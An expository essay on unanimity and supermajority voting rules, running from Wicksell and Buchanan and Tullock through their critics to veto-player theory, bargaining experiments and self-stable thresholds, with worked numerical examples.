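Wicksell opposed the established order. He campaigned for birth control and universal suffrage, and once spent two months in prison for blasphemy. Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell* that Wicksell worried about both accidental majorities and the wealthy, who had disproportionate influence wherever the state approved taxes. A veto over taxes could protect poor people from paying for projects that mainly benefited the rich.

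### Spending and taxes in one vote

Parliaments usually decide what to spend and whom to tax in separate votes. Under Wicksell's rule, every spending proposal includes the taxes that will pay for it, and members vote on both together. If the proposal fails, its sponsors can propose the same project again with the cost divided differently. The project goes ahead and the tax is levied only if some version wins nearly everyone's consent.

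Suppose five households consider three projects that cost 100 each.

| Project | Worth to each household | Total worth | Votes if each pays 20 | Shares that all five would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 45, 35, 25, 15, 5 | 125 | 3 of 5 | 36, 28, 20, 12, 4 |
| Harbour light | 55, 55, 5, 5, 5 | 125 | 2 of 5 | 44, 44, 4, 4, 4 |
| Statue | 27, 24, 21, 3, 0 | 75 | 3 of 5 | None |

The bridge is worth more than it costs, but with equal shares two households would veto it, because each would pay 20 for something worth only 15 to one and 5 to the other. If each household instead pays 80% of what the bridge is worth to it, all five gain. The harbour light would not win a majority with equal shares, but it passes unanimously when the two households that need it pay most of the cost. A majority would build the statue, although it costs 100 and is worth only 75 to the five households together.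 Unanimity prevents that, because any division of the cost would leave at least one household worse off.

Wicksell concluded that failure to find a division of the cost that everyone accepted was the only possible proof that a project, such as a bridge, was not worth having. The proof is weaker than he suggests, since a household that wants the bridge may still vote no in the hope of paying less. But the procedure has the great advantage that officials do not have to guess what the bridge is worth to anyone. Each household only has to decide whether it prefers the bridge and its share of the tax to having neither.

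Wicksell expected the unanimity rule to enlarge the state. He thought much of the bitter opposition to useful public institutions would disappear once people knew they would never pay more than their own representatives had accepted. James Buchanan, his best-known follower, hoped instead that requiring consent would restrain government.

### The limits Wicksell set

Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, describes unanimity as a principle that Wicksell relaxed in practice to something like three-quarters or seven-eighths. In a parliament of 200, seven-eighths is 175 votes, so at least 26 members are needed to block a proposal. Wicksell counted obstruction by a minority among the causes of political injustice, and he was willing to give up some of the protection that unanimity provides to reduce it.

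However, the loss of protection can be serious. If four of the five households can decide, they can build the statue by charging the fifth household 30 and themselves 25, 23, 20 and 2. Each of the four gains slightly, and the fifth pays for a statue that is worth nothing to it.

There is also a good statistical reason not to require everyone's consent. Rae (1975) points out in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that even a small chance of harming each person makes unanimity almost impossible in a large group. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1% chance of finding a tax plan unacceptable, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

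Near-unanimity in parliament also means little if parliament doesn't resemble the population. Wicksell therefore wanted universal suffrage and proportional representation. Under other electoral systems, a tenth of the voters might elect no one and so have no veto.

Wicksell exempted obligations the state had already taken on, such as interest on its debt. Without this exemption, a small minority could have forced the state to break its promises, because the default under his rule is no spending. As Rae notes, spending needs near-unanimous consent to continue as well as to increase. A town school open for 50 years would need the same support as a new one. For spending, at least, the rule protects taxpayers' money more than it protects existing institutions. Rae adds that the rule is undefined for decisions that do not involve spending, such as whether to ban a dangerous trade.

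Wicksell's last limit, which matters most for what followed, concerns the existing distribution of property and income. He held that taxes can be just only if that distribution is just. Where it is not, he thought society had a right and a duty to change it, and that waiting for the owners to agree would be asking too much. He also proposed confiscatory inheritance taxes to give people more equal opportunities. He meant near-unanimity for decisions such as who should pay for the bridge, and did not think it should let the heirs to a great estate veto a change in inheritance law.

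### Two costs of a voting rule

Buchanan came across Wicksell's untranslated book in a Chicago library in 1948. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Individualistic Approach to Fiscal Policy*, the book taught him to treat taxes as the prices citizens pay for public services. Drivers who reject a petrol tax with no stated purpose may accept one that pays for roads.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a theory of how high a voting threshold should be. According to the preface, Buchanan was mainly responsible for giving unanimity its special place in the theory, and Tullock for insisting that the cost of reaching decisions must count against it.

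Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers one person who must choose a voting rule for some public activity without knowing which proposals will come up. *External costs* are what this person expects to lose through other people's decisions. They are highest when any single citizen can act for everyone. For example, if anyone could order street repairs at the town's expense, people would order too many repairs to their own streets. External costs fall as more people must agree, and disappear at unanimity, because nobody willingly agrees to a decision that harms them.

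*Decision costs* are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, and rise steeply near unanimity, where any voter can hold out for better terms. The best threshold minimizes the sum of external and decision costs.

Suppose x is the share of votes that a proposal needs, external costs are 100(1 − x)² and decision costs are 50x². The figures are invented, but the curves have roughly the shape that Buchanan and Tullock describe. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as it reduces external costs faster than it increases decision costs. The two rates are equal when 200(1 − x) = 100x, which gives x = 2/3.

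| Share of votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 2/3 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 9/10 | 1 | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose that the person would bear a cost of 40 if the government left this activity alone, perhaps because neighbours do not clear their fire hazards. Public action is then worthwhile only if the threshold is between about 46% and 88%, because outside that range its total cost exceeds 40. Unanimity removes every risk of a bad collective decision, but its total cost is 50, so the person would rather put up with the fire hazards.

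Different activities need different thresholds. If a town can take people's homes, external costs might be 900(1 − x)², and the best threshold would be about 95%. If bad decisions do little damage and external costs are only 25(1 − x)², the best threshold is one-third. As an example of a high threshold, Buchanan and Tullock give zoning laws, which may require nearly all neighbouring owners to agree before a city changes the permitted use of a plot.

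The model gives no special place to simple majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock thought that 51% was hardly better than 49%, and challenged anyone who disagreed to show that one of the cost curves bends sharply at the midpoint. A reasonable answer is that two majorities cannot exist at once, as they observe in a later chapter (in the Liberty Fund edition). With a threshold of one-third, one group of councillors could order a road built and another could order its removal. Any threshold below one-half therefore exposes a group to contradictory decisions, and the curves leave out that cost.

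### Consent to the rules

If a group needs a rule for choosing its voting rule, it also needs a rule for choosing that rule, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock stopped the regress by assuming that everyone must agree to the most basic rules, which they called the constitution. Those rules could allow a majority to decide ordinary questions. People who lost a vote would have no complaint against the procedure, since they had accepted it in advance and expected to gain from it overall.

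Buchanan and Tullock argue that everyone can agree on a lasting rule because people do not know how it will affect them when they choose it, just as card players can agree on fair rules before they see their hands. Suppose a rule would bring each landlord 10 and cost each tenant 15. Someone who is equally likely to become either expects to lose 2.5 and opposes the rule. Only people who see more than a 60% chance of being landlords have reason to support it. If nobody can be that sure, self-interest leads everyone to reject the rule.

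The Fraser Institute's *Constitutional Economics* applies this idea to a tax that rises steeply with income. High earners are likely to oppose the tax if it will last only a year or two, but they may view it more favorably if it will last for decades, because their own incomes could fall in that time. A longer-lasting rule is thus easier to agree on, but people who come to regret it are bound by it for longer.

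Yudkowsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion about his AI's initial dynamic, which he wanted a strong majority to be able to rewrite. Buchanan and Tullock required the most agreement for the founding rules, which is where Yudkowsky most feared requiring too much. Their founders negotiate for themselves and can refuse a bad constitution, whereas Yudkowsky's programmers would write the first version for everybody else. But the founders' descendants are in much the same position as the people those programmers would affect. The philosopher William Godwin raised this problem in the 1790s when he asked why a contract his father had made before he was born should bind him.

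In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), the economist Viktor Vanberg argued that members of an association may sensibly give up their veto over particular changes to its constitution, because they can still resign. He acknowledged that states are a harder case, since most people are born into them. Leaving a state may also take years, money and another country's permission.

Buchanan and Tullock also required the people who write a constitution to be equals, in the sense that no permanent group can expect to dominate the others. They thought some movement between groups was enough to meet this condition, but said that their analysis had little relevance to societies sharply divided by class, race or religion in which one side already has a clear advantage. They accepted that in some societies no constitution of the kind they described would be possible, and that some groups would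 tyrannise others.

### The status-quo objection

Critics from very different political camps argued that the theory favours existing arrangements. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, called the unanimity rule a "fallacious support for the status quo" in a 1960 letter about the book's manuscript, reprinted as *Buchanan and Tullock's The Calculus of Consent* (2012). He argued that distinguishing the constitution from everyday decisions let Buchanan and Tullock admit that a government was taking from some people to benefit others and still claim that everybody had consented.

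Buchanan and Tullock wrote that a potential thief would support laws against theft because he also wants to protect his own property. Rothbard found this absurd. A professional thief knows that he lives by stealing and would benefit from weaker laws. The same is true of the landlord who is 90% sure of remaining one. Uncertainty creates agreement only among people who are uncertain, and many people know which side of a law they will be on.

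Rothbard also called the phrase "relative unanimity" misleading. If most of a town forces a few holdouts to pay for a road, the majority saves time and the holdouts lose money. He asked why only the majority's costs should count as society's. The Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent* treats the exclusion of dissenters as his best point. The objection is fair against the phrase but weaker against the theory, which explicitly counts the losses of outvoted people as external costs. Rothbard's objection about the thief is stronger, because it challenges the claim that people like the holdouts consented at all.

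Rothbard wanted more protection against the state, while Rae and the political philosopher Brian Barry worried about the people whom a state harms by failing to act. In *Political Argument* (1965), Barry pointed out that a group can use a veto to protect itself or to demand privileges from the others in return for approving a worthwhile project. Rae objected that the case for unanimity depends on assuming that an unwanted decision is much worse than the absence of a wanted one. If the two are equally bad, Taylor's proof favours a simple majority.

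The earlier cost curves can show how much this assumption matters. Suppose that a person's external costs stay the same, but they also lose 100x² because measures they need fail to pass. This loss is the mirror image of the external costs, so the best threshold would be one-half without decision costs. With them, the total is 100(1 − x)² + 150x², and the best threshold falls from two-thirds to 40%. A group that wants to avoid contradictory decisions would then choose a simple majority instead of a supermajority.

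Buchanan and Tullock accounted for some of the losses from inaction. They compared public action with the cost of leaving an activity in private hands, and they said that decision costs should include the value of bargains that people fail to make. The curve for failed measures therefore counts some losses twice. But their account omits other losses, because a reform can fail even when nobody haggles. For example, if tenants cannot afford to buy out their landlord's power to evict them without notice, there is no missed bargain to include in decision costs.

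Their hayride example shows the same weakness. A hundred people on a wagon reach a fork, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. If a decision needs 75 votes, the wagon stops. Buchanan and Tullock deny that the 26 rule the others, because the 26 don't get to go left either. Their argument is convincing as long as everyone wants to keep moving. But if the 26 are happy where they are, stopping gives them what they want. People who profit from an existing law are in that position when somebody proposes to repeal it.

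Buchanan and Tullock replied that political choices are rarely like a fork in the road. In a group of three, one member may want to fish together, another to gather coconuts alone and the third to organise a watch against attack. They can trade support until all three gain. Rae agreed that compromises are possible but said that a compromise is one more outcome that rules out the others. If the three fail to agree, they still end up with an outcome, which may suit one of them much better than the other two.

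Rae used an example about distribution. Under a right of consent, he wrote, "my twenty-seventh fur coat" is safe from the claims of somebody else's sick child unless he chooses to give it up. Under this rule, taking the coat is a harm that needs the owner's consent, but leaving the child sick needs nobody's.

### Paying people to give up an advantage

Reformers can seek unanimous consent by compensating the people who would otherwise lose. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock consider a factory whose smoke dirties nearby homes. If the smoke does more harm than it would cost to stop it, the residents can pay for the equipment and everyone will be at least as well off as before. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if no such payment could win everyone's consent, even if negotiating cost nothing, the harm "is only apparent and not real".

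Suppose the filter costs 100 and the residents are poor and can pay at most 60. The factory keeps smoking. Now suppose the law had given the residents a right to clean air, and they would want at least 150 to give it up. The factory would buy the filter for 100 rather than pay them 150, so the air would be clean. The smoke and the people are the same in both cases, but by Buchanan and Tullock's test the harm is only apparent in the first and real in the second. Rae thought their analysis of such cases was simply incorrect. At the very least, we cannot use the test to judge whether the smoke is harmful until somebody has decided who owns the air.

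Compensation works better when the people who want reform can afford to pay it. If a sugar tariff brings growers 40 and costs consumers 60, the consumers can pay the growers 50 to accept its repeal, leaving both sides 10 better off. But the consumers are still 50 worse off than if the tariff had never existed, and other industries have learned that they can profit by acquiring a privilege and selling it back. A grower who bought land at a price that reflected the tariff has some claim to the money, but one who lobbied for the tariff last year has a much weaker claim.

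The most troubling example is the abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment weakened opposition to abolition, which is a strong practical argument for it. But it also treated the owners as giving up something that belonged to them. Holding a veto would not have helped the enslaved, because they needed the law to change.

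Tullock answered Rae in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975). He noted that market trade, which takes place by consent, comes close to Pareto optimality when its effects on outsiders are trivial. He also cited work on how redistribution can be a Pareto improvement. If well-off people care about the poor, they may prefer a tax that makes all of them contribute over each giving separately. Tullock added that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money within the middle class, and relatively little goes from rich to poor.

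That last point is a reason not to assume that majority rule will help the person with the sick child. Rae acknowledged that other voting rules share many of the faults he found in unanimity. But redistribution by consent gives the poor only what the rich are willing to give, so people the rich dislike or overlook may get nothing.

### Starting from here

Buchanan's deeper defence was that reform has to begin with the world as it is. "We start from here", he often said. People voting on a new rule compare it with the current one, so a reformer who wants their agreement must offer them something better. In another contribution to the Liberty Fund discussion, the economist Peter Boettke described the reformer's proposals as hypotheses, which others disprove by refusing to agree. On this view, economists have no authority to declare a change good for people who vote against it.

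This is sound advice about persuasion. People who can block a reform will do so whether or not they deserve their advantages, and paying them may be cheaper than fighting them. But it doesn't follow that their refusal counts against the reform, since a slave owner who votes against abolition shows only that he expects to lose by it.

Buchanan accepted that the status quo could be unjust. According to the Fraser Institute, he responded by imagining people negotiating a social contract from anarchy, where no institution gave anyone an advantage. If present arrangements gave some people benefits that they would lose under such a contract, others could justifiably reject the status quo as a starting point. The Fraser Institute gives apartheid, India's caste system and American slavery as examples of such arrangements.

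That answer keeps the theory from justifying slavery, but it gives up much of what made unanimity attractive. People speak for themselves in a real vote, whereas in an imaginary one somebody has to decide what equals would have accepted, and thoughtful people will disagree about that. By 1975 Buchanan was disturbed that his theory could "rationalize almost any conceivable decision rule", and he credited critics on the right with noticing this. Rothbard had written something close to it 15 years earlier.

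In his 1998 foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, Robert Tollison calls the charge of conservatism short-sighted because the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority rule. The charge is too broad if it means that the theory always favours existing policies. Wicksell's default was no spending, and Buchanan and Tullock recommended unanimity for very few everyday decisions. But the book's influence on other economists does not answer Barry and Rae's objection, which holds wherever the people who suffer under an existing arrangement have too little to offer those who benefit from it.

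Wicksell had seen this problem, and his readers disagree about how much of his theory depends on solving it. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006) traces the work of Buchanan and the public finance economist Richard Musgrave to Wicksell's essay. Musgrave treated the distribution of income as a separate task for government, so that citizens' willingness to pay for public services would reflect a fair starting point. Buchanan built on the idea of taxation as voluntary exchange and looked for agreement starting from the positions people already held.

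On this point Musgrave is closer to Wicksell. The five households' votes are good evidence of what the bridge is worth to them only if a household that offers 4 does so because it has little use for a bridge. If it offers 4 because that is all the money it has, its vote reflects its poverty more than its need for the bridge. But Musgrave's approach also requires people to decide what distribution would be fair, and they cannot wait for unanimous consent. Wicksell's rule would protect a taxpayer from paying for his neighbours' statue, but people would have to use some other rule to decide how much of his property was rightfully his, and a majority could abuse that rule too.

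## How vetoes keep policy where it is

Wicksell's five households could divide the cost of a bridge until everyone gained. Many political choices make that harder. A retirement age can only go up or down, and people who want it higher lose when it falls. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory about which policies can change in such conflicts. He uses the term *veto player* for any person or group that must agree before a policy can change, such as a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a governing coalition.

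### Three vetoes on one line

Suppose three veto players set a policy on a scale from 0 to 10, such as the generosity of a state pension. Their favourite points are 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to their own point. If the policy is now at 4, it stays there, because the player at 2 vetoes any increase and the player at 8 vetoes any cut. The same is true of any policy between 2 and 8.

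If the policy is at 1, all three players want it higher. But the player at 2 will veto anything above 3, because it would be farther from 2 than the status quo is. The policy can therefore only move to a point between 1 and 3.

| Status quo | Where it can move if all three must agree | Where it can move if two of the three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0 and 4 | Between 0 and 10 |
| 1 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 1 and 9 |
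| 4 | Nowhere | Between 4 and 6 |
| 5 | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| 9 | Between 7 and 9 | Between 1 and 9 |

The range of policies that nobody can change, here from 2 to 8, is the *gridlock interval*. Under majority rule it shrinks to a single point, the middle player's favourite policy. The players at 5 and 8 can then move a policy of 4 towards 6 even though the player at 2 objects.

When the status quo lies outside the gridlock interval, the outcome depends heavily on who writes the proposal. If the status quo is 0 and the others can only accept or refuse, the player at 8 will propose something just under 4, while the player at 2 will propose 2. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that presidents are therefore weaker lawmakers than their title suggests. In most presidential systems the legislature writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it, whereas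 in parliamentary systems the government usually writes it.

### When another veto makes no difference

Tsebelis (1995), who introduced the theory, expected change to become harder with more veto players, greater distance between them and greater unity within each one. But an additional player makes change harder only if their position is outside the range of the existing players. A fourth veto player at 6 would change nothing, because someone at 6 accepts any change that the players at 2 and 8 both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A fourth player at 9 would stretch the gridlock interval to 9. Moving the player at 8 out to 10 would stretch it to 10, but moving the player at 5 to 7 would have no effect. Two veto players at 1 and 9 therefore block more changes than ten players between 4 and 6 would.

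The same is true when a decision involves several issues. Policies can then be pictured as places on a map. If every existing veto player prefers a new policy to the status quo, their favourite points all lie on the new policy's side of a line drawn halfway between the two. Anyone whose favourite point is surrounded by theirs is also on that side and has no reason to object.

In the 1980s, France's socialist president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government. The government then had to pass the same measures through parliament as laws, which he could not veto. A president from the government's own majority would have had the same formal power to refuse but little reason to use it.

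Coalitions can create vetoes that are not in the constitution. Suppose five parties each hold a fifth of the seats, and their favourite policies are at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale. If any three parties can pass a law, 5 is the only policy that cannot be changed. If the parties at 5, 7 and 9 form a lasting government and any one of them can bring it down, no policy from 5 to 9 can be changed.

Absences can also raise the effective threshold. Under some procedures, the European Parliament can propose amendments only with an absolute majority of all its members, present or not. If a third of the members are away, an amendment needs the support of three-quarters of those who vote. Tsebelis reports that the Parliament's leaders moved votes to Wednesdays and made reducing absenteeism a priority.

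A wide gridlock interval restrains legislators more than it restrains judges. If a court interprets a pension law at 4 as though it were at 7, the players at 2, 5 and 8 cannot agree to reverse it. Tsebelis cites research finding that the European Court of Justice became less active after 1987, when member states gave up their vetoes over many European laws. He also credits the American veto system with letting the Supreme Court end school segregation. That example is weaker because the ruling rested on the constitution, so Congress could not have reversed it with an ordinary law however few veto players there were.

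### Sixty senators and a president

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the US Congress. He argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that overrides a president's veto or ends a filibuster (prolonged debate meant to prevent a vote), and rarely the one that completes a simple majority. Ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

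In a simple example that leaves out the House of Representatives, senators are numbered from 1 on the far left to 100 on the far right, and the president is well to the right. Moving policy to the right takes 60 votes, so it needs the support of senator 41. Moving it to the left takes 67 votes, because the president would veto it, so it needs the support of senator 67. Any policy in the gridlock interval, the range between those two senators' favourite points, is stuck. If a left-wing president takes over, the interval shifts to the range between senators 34 and 60.

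Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to family leave. President George H. W. Bush twice vetoed a bill giving workers unpaid leave, and its supporters lacked the votes to override him. Suppose the old law stood at senator 63's favourite point. Senator 67 would refuse any move to the left, so the law could not change under Bush. Once Bill Clinton took office in 1993, supporters only had to satisfy senator 60, who would accept anything down to about 57. Clinton signed the law within weeks.

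The gridlock interval is equally wide under either president, so Krehbiel expects gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that American governments passed about as many important laws when the parties shared power as when one party held it alone. Tsebelis gives a similar explanation for Mayhew's finding. The minority party has usually held at least 40 Senate seats, so most major bills have needed votes from both parties even when one party controlled the government. The filibuster explains less about the years before the 1970s, when senators seldom used it.

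### Buying consent

Payments like the one from sugar consumers to growers can also make it possible to change a policy inside the gridlock interval. In the earlier example with players at 2, 5 and 8, suppose each player loses 1 for every point of distance between the policy and their favourite. Moving the policy from 4 to 5 leaves the player at 2 worse off by 1 and each of the others better off by 1. If the other two each pay that player 0.6, all three come out ahead.

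If nothing hindered such bargains, the players would always end up at 5, where their combined losses are smallest. Majority rule leads to the same policy, but the player at 2 then loses 1 without compensation. With perfect bargaining, a veto therefore affects who bears the loss from a change but does not prevent it. In politics the compensation is often a vote on another bill or a project in someone's district, which is one reason American laws contain so many local favours.

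Real bargains often fail because each veto holder wants the largest share. Suppose a railway is worth 70 to a town and needs land from ten owners, each of whom would lose 5, leaving a surplus of 20 to share. If nine owners settle for 5, the tenth can hold out for anything up to 25, so everyone wants to settle last. If all ten demand 8, the land costs 80 and the town gives up the railway.

Hidden preferences make this worse, even if nobody holds out. Suppose each owner is equally likely to lose 2 or 8, and only the owner knows which. The town makes each owner one final offer and pays only if all accept. The railway is worth 7 times the number of owners whose land it needs.

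With one owner, the town offers 2, and the deal goes through exactly when the railway is worth more than the owner's loss. With ten owners, the railway is worth more than their combined losses 99% of the time, but the town cannot tell which owners need 8 and cannot afford to offer 8 to everyone. Its most profitable plan is to offer 8 to seven owners and 2 to the other three, which succeeds only if those three all have low losses, a one in eight chance. With 100 owners, the most profitable plan has about a one in 260,000 chance of succeeding.

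A lower threshold helps because the town can leave out an owner who asks too much. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, show that under unanimity, members who would do better if talks collapsed always get more from a deal. With any lower threshold, a strong fallback can be a disadvantage, because others look for partners who will accept less. But an owner the town leaves out may lose the land without fair payment, like the household that had to help pay for the statue.

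Side payments also matter when a group could learn from trying a reform. *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, by Anesi and Bowen, models a committee whose members choose repeatedly between a risky reform and a safe alternative. If nobody has a veto, even a little redistribution can be enough for the committee to experiment as much as it should. If some members have vetoes, the committee needs to be able to redistribute much more.

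### A majority that rejects its own gain

A group can also be biased towards the status quo when nobody has a veto. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* how this happens when voters do not know who will gain from a reform.

Suppose 100 people vote by simple majority on whether to open a country to trade. Forty work in export industries and know they will gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 will find better jobs and gain 1, while 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 60 has a one-third chance of gaining 1 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1, which is an expected loss of 1/3. They vote no, and the reform fails by 40 to 60, although 60 people would have gained from it.

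| What the voters know | Votes for the reform |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows whether they will gain | 60 |
| Only the 40 exporters know | 40 |
| Nobody knows anything about their own position | 100 |

The bottom row is the case Buchanan and Tullock relied on, in which everyone is equally uncertain and expects to gain 0.2 on average. Problems arise when only some people know whether they will gain or lose.

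Uncertainty can also make voters accept a reform that most will regret. Suppose ten of 100 voters know they will gain 4. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 4 and 70 will lose 1, but nobody knows which, so each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.1. All 100 vote yes, and 70 end up worse off. The bias toward the status quo arises because those 70 soon find out and can vote to repeal the reform, whereas voters who reject a good reform don't learn who would have gained and will probably reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik add that some voters will oppose a reform they expect others to repeal, because retraining for a new industry is not worthwhile if the old tariffs may return.

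The winners could promise to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid 0.8, each of the 40 losers would receive 1.2, and everyone would end up 0.2 ahead. But after the reform, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. A high threshold for cancelling the compensation can help the reform pass. If cancelling took 67 votes, the 40 losers could block the cancellation, so the 60 uncertain voters would have good reason to believe the promise.

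Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. These cases fit the model but do not test it well, since none involved a free vote and people who lost out had little chance to complain. A later comment under the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same trade model to argue that uncertainty can also help reforms last. Once people have moved into the industries that benefit, they will vote to keep a reform they would have rejected if they had known their prospects from the start.

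### Counting laws in western Europe

If Tsebelis is right, governments whose members disagree strongly should pass fewer important laws. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested this on 75 significant laws about working time and working conditions in 15 western European countries from 1981 to 1991. The further apart the veto players were ideologically, the fewer such laws they passed, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the one before.

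Seventy-five laws is only about one per country every two years, so a few unusual governments could affect the result. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Angelova and colleagues read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and recorded important changes in social, labour, economic and tax policy.

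When they analyzed all governments together, they found no support for the theory. Governments passed more reforms when the economy was weak and when they disagreed more with existing policy. Disagreement between coalition partners reduced the number of reforms only in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. Tsebelis's own result was also statistically significant only for those cabinets.

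Coalition partners elsewhere may not really have vetoes, which would explain this pattern. A coalition with more seats than it needs for a majority can pass a law without one of its members, while a minority government has to win votes from the opposition, whose views the original theory leaves out. Tsebelis had argued that ignoring a partner is politically damaging even when its votes are unnecessary. The larger study suggests that governments can often withstand the damage. It supports the basic reasoning about vetoes but weakens the claim that one can identify them by counting the parties in government.

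Other tests also give mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour-market reforms in 20 democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited ministers' power to pursue their party's aims. Angelova and colleagues also review a study of Irish bills that found only a slight effect and a study of 52 international labour conventions that found none. Counting laws gives only a rough measure of policy change, because one sweeping law may change more than ten modest ones. Budget studies partly avoid this problem by measuring how much spending shifts. In 19 rich countries between 1973 and 1990, budgets changed less when veto players were further apart.

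Stability can be valuable because businesses may invest more readily if they trust the government not to change the rules afterwards. But vetoes preserve bad policies as well as good ones. Tsebelis describes research by Robert Franzese, who found that countries with many veto players tended to keep the deficits they already had. Italy, for example, stayed deep in debt, while Switzerland continued to borrow little. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries. Federal systems, which have more veto players, kept inflation low in rich countries and high in developing ones.

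### A veto that pulls

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give one person a veto and keep everything else the same. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, describes experiments in which committees divided a sum of money that shrank whenever a proposal failed, by 50% in some committees and by 5% in others. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports that committees in which one member had a veto took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without a veto. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member with one, and the veto considerably increased proposers' power.

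In those experiments, a committee finished once it had divided the money. Many real committees meet again, and each decision stays in force until they replace it. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) shows that in this setting a veto can do much more than protect its holder from losses.

Suppose Vera has a veto and shares 60 tokens a round equally with Ann and Ben. A new division needs Vera's vote and one other. Vera proposes 35 for herself, 25 for Ann and nothing for Ben, and Ann votes yes. This division is now the status quo, so Ben will get nothing unless it changes. In the next round Vera offers him 5 and keeps 55, leaving Ann with nothing, and Ben votes yes. Vera's share has risen from 20 to 55, and a majority voted for both changes.

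Ann could anticipate this and demand more than 25, or refuse to abandon Ben. In Nunnari's main solution, far-sighted members do demand more, which slows Vera down, but she still eventually gets almost everything. If only Ann and Ben could make proposals, Vera could not increase her share.

Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students in committees of three, with 60 tokens to divide in each round. After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 50% in some sessions and 75% in others, and the higher chance gave players more reason to think ahead. The table shows how often committees kept the same kind of division in the next round.

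| Division now in force | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player has at least two-thirds | 98% | 97% |
| Everyone has at least a quarter | 80% | 55% |
| The other two share nearly all of it | 67% | 29% |

Veto players gradually gained, and once they had two-thirds of the money they almost never lost it. But fair divisions lasted far longer than the theory predicts, especially when players expected to meet again. Some students apparently saw that accepting a better offer now would leave them exposed later. In *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* (2025), Sethi and Verriest model how members without a veto can protect each other in this way, and their model fits the existing experiments better. Surprisingly, it also implies that the veto player may gain by letting the others make more of the proposals, because that can break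 up their cooperation.

On the line from 0 to 10, Vera could only block changes or approve ones she liked, but in the experiments, where the group divides money, she can always offer one member something at another's expense, so policy keeps moving towards her.

### Rules that survive a vote on the rules

Members who dislike a veto may try to abolish it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that democracies were more likely to weaken or abolish veto institutions, such as upper houses, when those institutions were restrictive and often had a different political make-up from the government. The vetoes that survive long enough to be studied may therefore be the ones that obstruct least, which complicates the studies of law-making.

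In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000, final version 2004), the economists Barbera and Jackson asked which voting rules would survive if members could use them to change the rules. They call a threshold of s votes *self-stable* if no other threshold is preferred by s or more members. In their model, members do not yet know what proposals will come up, but each member has a known chance of favouring change. As in Rae's model, it is as bad for a member when a change they oppose passes as when a change they favour fails.

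One of their examples has ten voters. Four are conservatives, who each have a 1% chance of supporting any proposal, and six are reformers, who each have a 99% chance. The reformers would most like a threshold of 4 and the conservatives a threshold of 8. If the group starts with a simple majority of six votes, the reformers can lower the threshold to 4. But the four conservatives then have enough votes to raise it to 8, where almost no proposal would pass, and the six reformers can't lower it again. Reformers who thought ahead would keep the majority rule, but the definition of self-stability does not assume that voters think ahead.

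If everyone has the same chance of favouring change, simple majority is self-stable, even if that chance is only 1%, because each person is more likely to be on the larger side of any vote than on the smaller one. In some groups whose members have different chances of favouring change, no rule is self-stable. In one group of five, for example, two members can raise the threshold from 2 votes to 3, and the other three can then lower it again.

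Many constitutions avoid this by setting a separate threshold for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson proved that simple majority for ordinary decisions always stays in place if changing it requires unanimity, because at least one member will object to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it. A two-thirds requirement does not always protect it. For example, with five conservatives and 11 reformers, the reformers have 69% of the votes and would lower the threshold for ordinary decisions from nine to six.

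California had the opposite arrangement, with a rule that was easier to change than to satisfy. Until 2000, local school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. That year they lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote, less than a school bond would need even under the new rule.

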